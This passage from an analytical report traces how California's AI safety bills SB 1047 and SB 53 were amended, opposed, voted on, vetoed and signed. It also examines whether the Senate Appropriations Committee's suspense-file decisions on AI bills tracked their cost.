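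Most of the letter matched parts of the bill to the working group's recommendations. The sponsors also wrote that SB 53 would not burden smaller companies and would require little more of large ones than they already did voluntarily. These arguments supported the bill better on policy grounds than on budget grounds, but they may have mattered to the committee because Newsom had commissioned the working group's report and would decide whether to sign the bill.

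### The cuts of August and September 2025

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released SB 53 on August 29. The committee probably removed the bill's independent audits. The staff analysis of August 20 still described them, but they were absent from the version just before the September 5 rewrite, according to the texts on CalMatters' page for SB 53. Removing the audits would have saved the state little, because developers would have paid the auditors and the Attorney General would have received only a summary of each audit.

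The September 5 amendments went further. They replaced the detailed safety protocols with the more general framework and took away the Attorney General's power to update the bill's definitions. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of September 11 lists other cuts that the Assembly had made by then:

- The strictest duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
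- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- A false statement no longer broke the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.
- Risk assessments of models that a company used only internally no longer had to be public. Large developers would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

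One change since the bill's first Senate hearings, however, broadened its definition of the gravest risks by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

Privacy committee staff wrote that the Assembly had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the law "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". This is good evidence that opposition shaped the cuts as a whole. It is much harder to tell which group obtained which cut, or whether Wiener offered some to improve the chance of a signature.

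### The objections that remained

Anthropic supported the amended SB 53. It preferred the bill's disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said the disclosure requirements would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. It also warned that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had opposed SB 1047 outright. They now opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. The privacy committee's analysis quotes objections from their letter, but none of those quoted are about the cost to the state.

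They objected most prominently to judging developers by their size. A small company could build a dangerous model, they wrote, and they quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics. Wiener answered that the bill should apply only to a few well-resourced companies and their most advanced models. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million exempted more companies from the strictest duties but strengthened this objection. The change was also one of the clearest departures from the working group's advice.

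Wiener pointed out that companies could redact trade secrets from what they published. The trade groups replied that justifying each redaction was itself a burden, and that the state might not keep the confidential summaries safe. The September amendments exempted those summaries from public records requests and told the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to them, but companies still had to explain their redactions.

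The groups also saw no need for a whistleblower law for one industry, because existing law already protected people who reported illegal or unsafe practices. The sponsors replied, drawing on the working group, that a company could take a serious risk with an AI model without breaking any law. The sponsors' argument seems stronger, since AI has few rules of its own. The Assembly kept the protection for reports of catastrophic risk but gave it to fewer people.

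Finally, the groups said a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. The bill set $1 million as the maximum, with the amount depending on how serious the violation was, but did not include the 60-day correction period.

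## How the committee and the Senate voted, and how other AI bills fared

No member of the Senate Appropriations Committee voted against SB 1047 or SB 53. Both bills then passed the full Senate with almost no opposition, and most of the Senate votes against them came after the Assembly amended them. Over the two May hearings, the committee passed about 73% of the bills before it, including 14 of 20 AI bills.

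### The votes on both bills

The table lists yes votes before no votes. The totals come from LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) and *CA SB53* (2025), except those for the last votes on SB 1047, which come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Stage | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11-0 | 13-0 |
| Senate Judiciary Committee | 9-0 | 13-0 |
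| Senate Appropriations Committee, referral to the suspense file | 7-0 | 6-0 |
| Senate Appropriations Committee, release | 5-0 | 6-0 |
| Senate floor | 32-1 | 37-0 |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9-1 | 12-0 |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8-0 | 10-0 |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11-3 | 11-1 |
| Assembly privacy committee, second vote | None | 12-1 |
| Assembly floor | 48-16 | 59-7 |
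| Senate concurrence | 30-9 | 29-8 |
| Governor | Veto | Signature |

Some early reports gave lower vote totals, because legislators can add their votes after a roll call as long as the result stays the same. Fortune (2024) reported the Assembly's vote on SB 1047 as 41-9, and the first reports of the concurrence vote gave 29-9. For SB 53, LegiScan lists the privacy committee's July vote as 10-0 in its roll calls but 9-0 in its bill history.

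All seven members of the Senate Appropriations Committee voted to send SB 1047 to the suspense file on May 6, 2024. Ten days later the five Democrats voted to release it, and the two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The Republicans mostly either joined the Democrats that day or voted no, and fewer than a dozen of the 254 bills that passed did so by 5-0. Neither Republican voted on SB 1047 on the Senate floor the following week.

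At least one Republican voted to release SB 53, since the committee had only five Democrats and the vote was 6-0. No bill received more than six votes at that hearing, so the seventh member was probably absent rather than avoiding a vote on SB 53. The bill was uncontroversial at this point, and the Judiciary Committee had recommended it for the consent calendar, the list of bills that the legislature passes without debate.

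### Why opposition grew at concurrence

Between the Senate's first and last votes, opposition to SB 1047 grew from one senator to nine, and opposition to SB 53 grew from none to eight. The simplest explanation, that the Assembly had changed the bills and lobbying had increased, fits SB 53 well but SB 1047 less well.

SB 53 had gained its safety duties by the time it returned to the Senate in September 2025. Only three senators had not voted for the bill in May, so at least five of the eight who opposed it in September had changed their votes. They were probably all Republicans. The party held ten of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans had supported the earlier version.

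The Assembly, by contrast, had weakened SB 1047, largely as opponents wanted. If senators had been responding only to the text, opposition should have fallen.

The increase also makes the change of opinion look larger than it was. In May 2024 Shannon Grove was the only senator to vote no, but seven others did not vote, according to the roll call on CalMatters. Five of the seven were Republicans, and a sixth, Marie Alvarado-Gil, switched from Democrat to Republican that August. Two Republicans, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Scott Wilk, voted yes.

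At the time of the concurrence vote, the Senate had nine Republicans, and nine senators voted no. If these were the same nine people, six of them had moved from not voting to voting no, and only Ochoa Bogh and Wilk had switched from yes. Yes votes fell from 32 to 30. Republicans may have had little reason to take a position on an obscure bill in May, and more reason in August, after it had become nationally controversial.

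The Assembly votes are better evidence that SB 1047 also lost some Democrats. Jacqui Irwin and Liz Ortega voted for it in the privacy committee in June 2024, and Wendy Carrillo and Carlos Villapudua voted for it in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August. None of the four was among the 48 members who voted for it on the floor. Some may have been absent. The amendments had mostly weakened the bill, so the four are unlikely to have dropped their support because it had become too strict. Lobbying is a more plausible reason, though a roll call cannot show why members voted as they did.

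Even after the safety duties had been added to SB 53, it received 55 Democratic and four Republican votes in the Assembly, compared with 46 and two for SB 1047. Irwin and Ortega voted for it, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). So did Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, Republicans who had voted against SB 1047 in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Party therefore does not fully explain the votes, and at least some members seem to have found SB 53 more acceptable.

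### The veto and the signing

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller models could be just as dangerous. The cost to the state played no visible part in this objection.

The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. SB 53 had more than two-thirds in both houses, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

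### Caballero's record

Caballero seems to have supported both bills throughout. She voted to release SB 1047 from the suspense file and voted for it on the Senate floor. If all nine votes against concurrence came from Republicans, at most one Democrat did not vote for the final version, so she very probably voted for it too. Her vote in the Judiciary Committee is less certain, because two of its 11 members did not vote.

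Caballero voted for SB 53 in the Judiciary Committee, where all 13 members supported it. She very probably voted yes in Appropriations as well, since many other bills passed 5-1 that day, apparently with all five Democrats in favor and the one Republican present against. Nobody opposed SB 53 on the Senate floor in May.

These votes are weak evidence of what Caballero thinks of AI regulation, because nearly every Democrat in the Senate voted the same way. Her remarks about the suspense file concerned the budget. Her own technology bill, SB 690, became law in 2026 and ended private lawsuits under part of California's wiretapping law, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the session. Businesses would welcome that change, but it does not show that she opposed rules for AI developers.

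### How many bills the committee held

The Senate Appropriations Committee held 87 of 341 bills on May 16, 2024, or about 26%, and about 125 of 432 on May 23, 2025, or 29%. A bill chosen at random had roughly a 74% chance of passing at the 2024 hearing and a 71% chance at the 2025 hearing, so the chance of two such bills, one from each hearing, both passing was about 53%. Even without special treatment, then, Wiener's two bills were slightly more likely than not to both pass.

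Wiener's other bills do not suggest much favoritism either. He had 28 bills at the two hearings, including SB 1047 and SB 53, and the committee held six, or 21%. That is a little below the overall rate, but two more held bills would have put him slightly above it.

Caballero did much better with her own bills. The committee passed 20 of her 21 and held the other, a bill on workers' compensation. Her position as chair probably helped, though she may also have known better than most senators what the committee would accept and written her bills accordingly.

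### AI bills in 2024 and 2025

The table lists the other AI bills at the two hearings, with the committee's decisions from its 2024 results and 2025 results.

| Year | Bill | Subject | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 892 | Standards for AI services that the state buys | Passed 7-0 |
| 2024 | SB 893 | A state AI research hub | Passed 7-0 |
| 2024 | SB 896 | State agencies' use of generative AI | Passed as amended 7-0 |
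| 2024 | SB 942 | Identifying AI-generated content | Passed as amended 5-0 |
| 2024 | SB 1288 | A working group on AI in public schools | Passed as amended 7-0 |
| 2024 | SB 970 | AI technology | Held |
| 2025 | SB 7 | Automated decisions in employment | Passed 5-1 |
| 2025 | SB 11 | AI technology | Passed as amended 6-0 |
| 2025 | SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Passed 5-0 |
| 2025 | SB 420 | Automated decision systems | Passed as amended 4-1 |
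| 2025 | SB 503 | AI in health care | Passed 6-0 |
| 2025 | SB 524 | AI in law enforcement | Passed as amended 5-1 |
| 2025 | SB 833 | Human oversight of automated systems in critical infrastructure | Passed 6-0 |
| 2025 | SB 44 | Neural data from brain-computer interfaces | Held |
| 2025 | SB 366 | AI in employment | Held |
| 2025 | SB 468 | Personal information in high-risk AI systems | Held |
| 2025 | SB 579 | A working group on mental health and AI | Held |
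| 2025 | SB 813 | Multistakeholder regulatory organizations | Held |

Including Wiener's bills, the committee passed six of seven AI bills in 2024 and eight of 13 in 2025. Its combined pass rate of 70% was close to the 73% for all bills. The AI rate would be 74% if three 2025 bills on pricing algorithms, all of which passed, were also counted as AI bills.

The committee gave no reasons for holding the six bills. One was Angelique Ashby's SB 970, which the committee held in 2024 even though she was a member. By the next year she had left the committee, and it passed her SB 11, which had the same subject line.

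No committee member voted against an AI bill in 2024, but three AI bills drew opposing votes in 2025. All three concerned how employers, police and other organizations use automated systems. SB 53 covered only a few AI developers, which may be one reason it met less resistance.

The May hearings covered only Senate bills. AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025, both on automated decisions about people, began in the Assembly and so could reach the committee only later in the year. AB 2930 would have required companies to assess their automated decision tools every year and to tell people when a tool was helping to make an important decision about them.

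### AI bills in 2026

The legislature passed several more AI bills in 2026, and Newsom signed at least four of the main ones, according to WilmerHale:

- SB 947 bars employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, arguing that its broad definitions would make it hard to follow.
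- SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots. It requires independent safety audits and lets families sue over harm.
- AB 1405 and SB 813 create a system for independent organizations to audit AI.

SB 947 and SB 1119 covered subjects that the committee had considered in 2025 in SB 7 and SB 243. The audit laws set up a framework for auditors but did not restore the audit requirement that the Assembly had removed from SB 53.

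A held bill can still become law. The committee held SB 813 in May 2025, but California's legislative sessions last two years, and the bill became law in the second year. The committee's decision delayed it by about a year at most.

### Whether cost predicts the outcome

A high cost did not stop an AI bill from passing. The committee released SB 1047 with its expensive new office still in the bill. A year later it held SB 579, which would have set up a working group and was probably much cheaper, since working groups usually need little more than staff time and expenses.

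Similar proposals also had different results in different years. The committee held a bill for a general AI working group in 2019, passed one for an AI working group on schools in 2024, and held one for a mental health group in 2025. In 2023 it held SB 313, by Senator Bill Dodd, which would have created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence. The next year it passed SB 1047, which also proposed a new office, and Dodd's SB 896, which gave much of the work to existing agencies.

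SB 896 may have passed because it was cheaper than SB 313, but the committee also had a new chair by then, and the bills differed in other ways. Overlap with other bills does not seem to have mattered much, since the committee passed both SB 893, which included a research hub, and SB 1047, which included a plan for CalCompute, despite its staff's warning about duplication.

These cases show that cost was not decisive, but they do not show that it was unimportant. The committee held only six of the 20 AI bills, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Most of the cheapest bills are also not on the suspense file, which makes any effect of cost harder to see among those that are. Amendments complicate the comparison too, because the committee can make an expensive bill cheaper and then pass it. It amended eight of the 14 AI bills it passed.

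A proper test would compare the cost estimates for all 773 bills at the two hearings, accounting for each bill's author and how much the committee amended it. Caballero's success with her own bills suggests that a bill's author could matter at least as much as its estimated cost.
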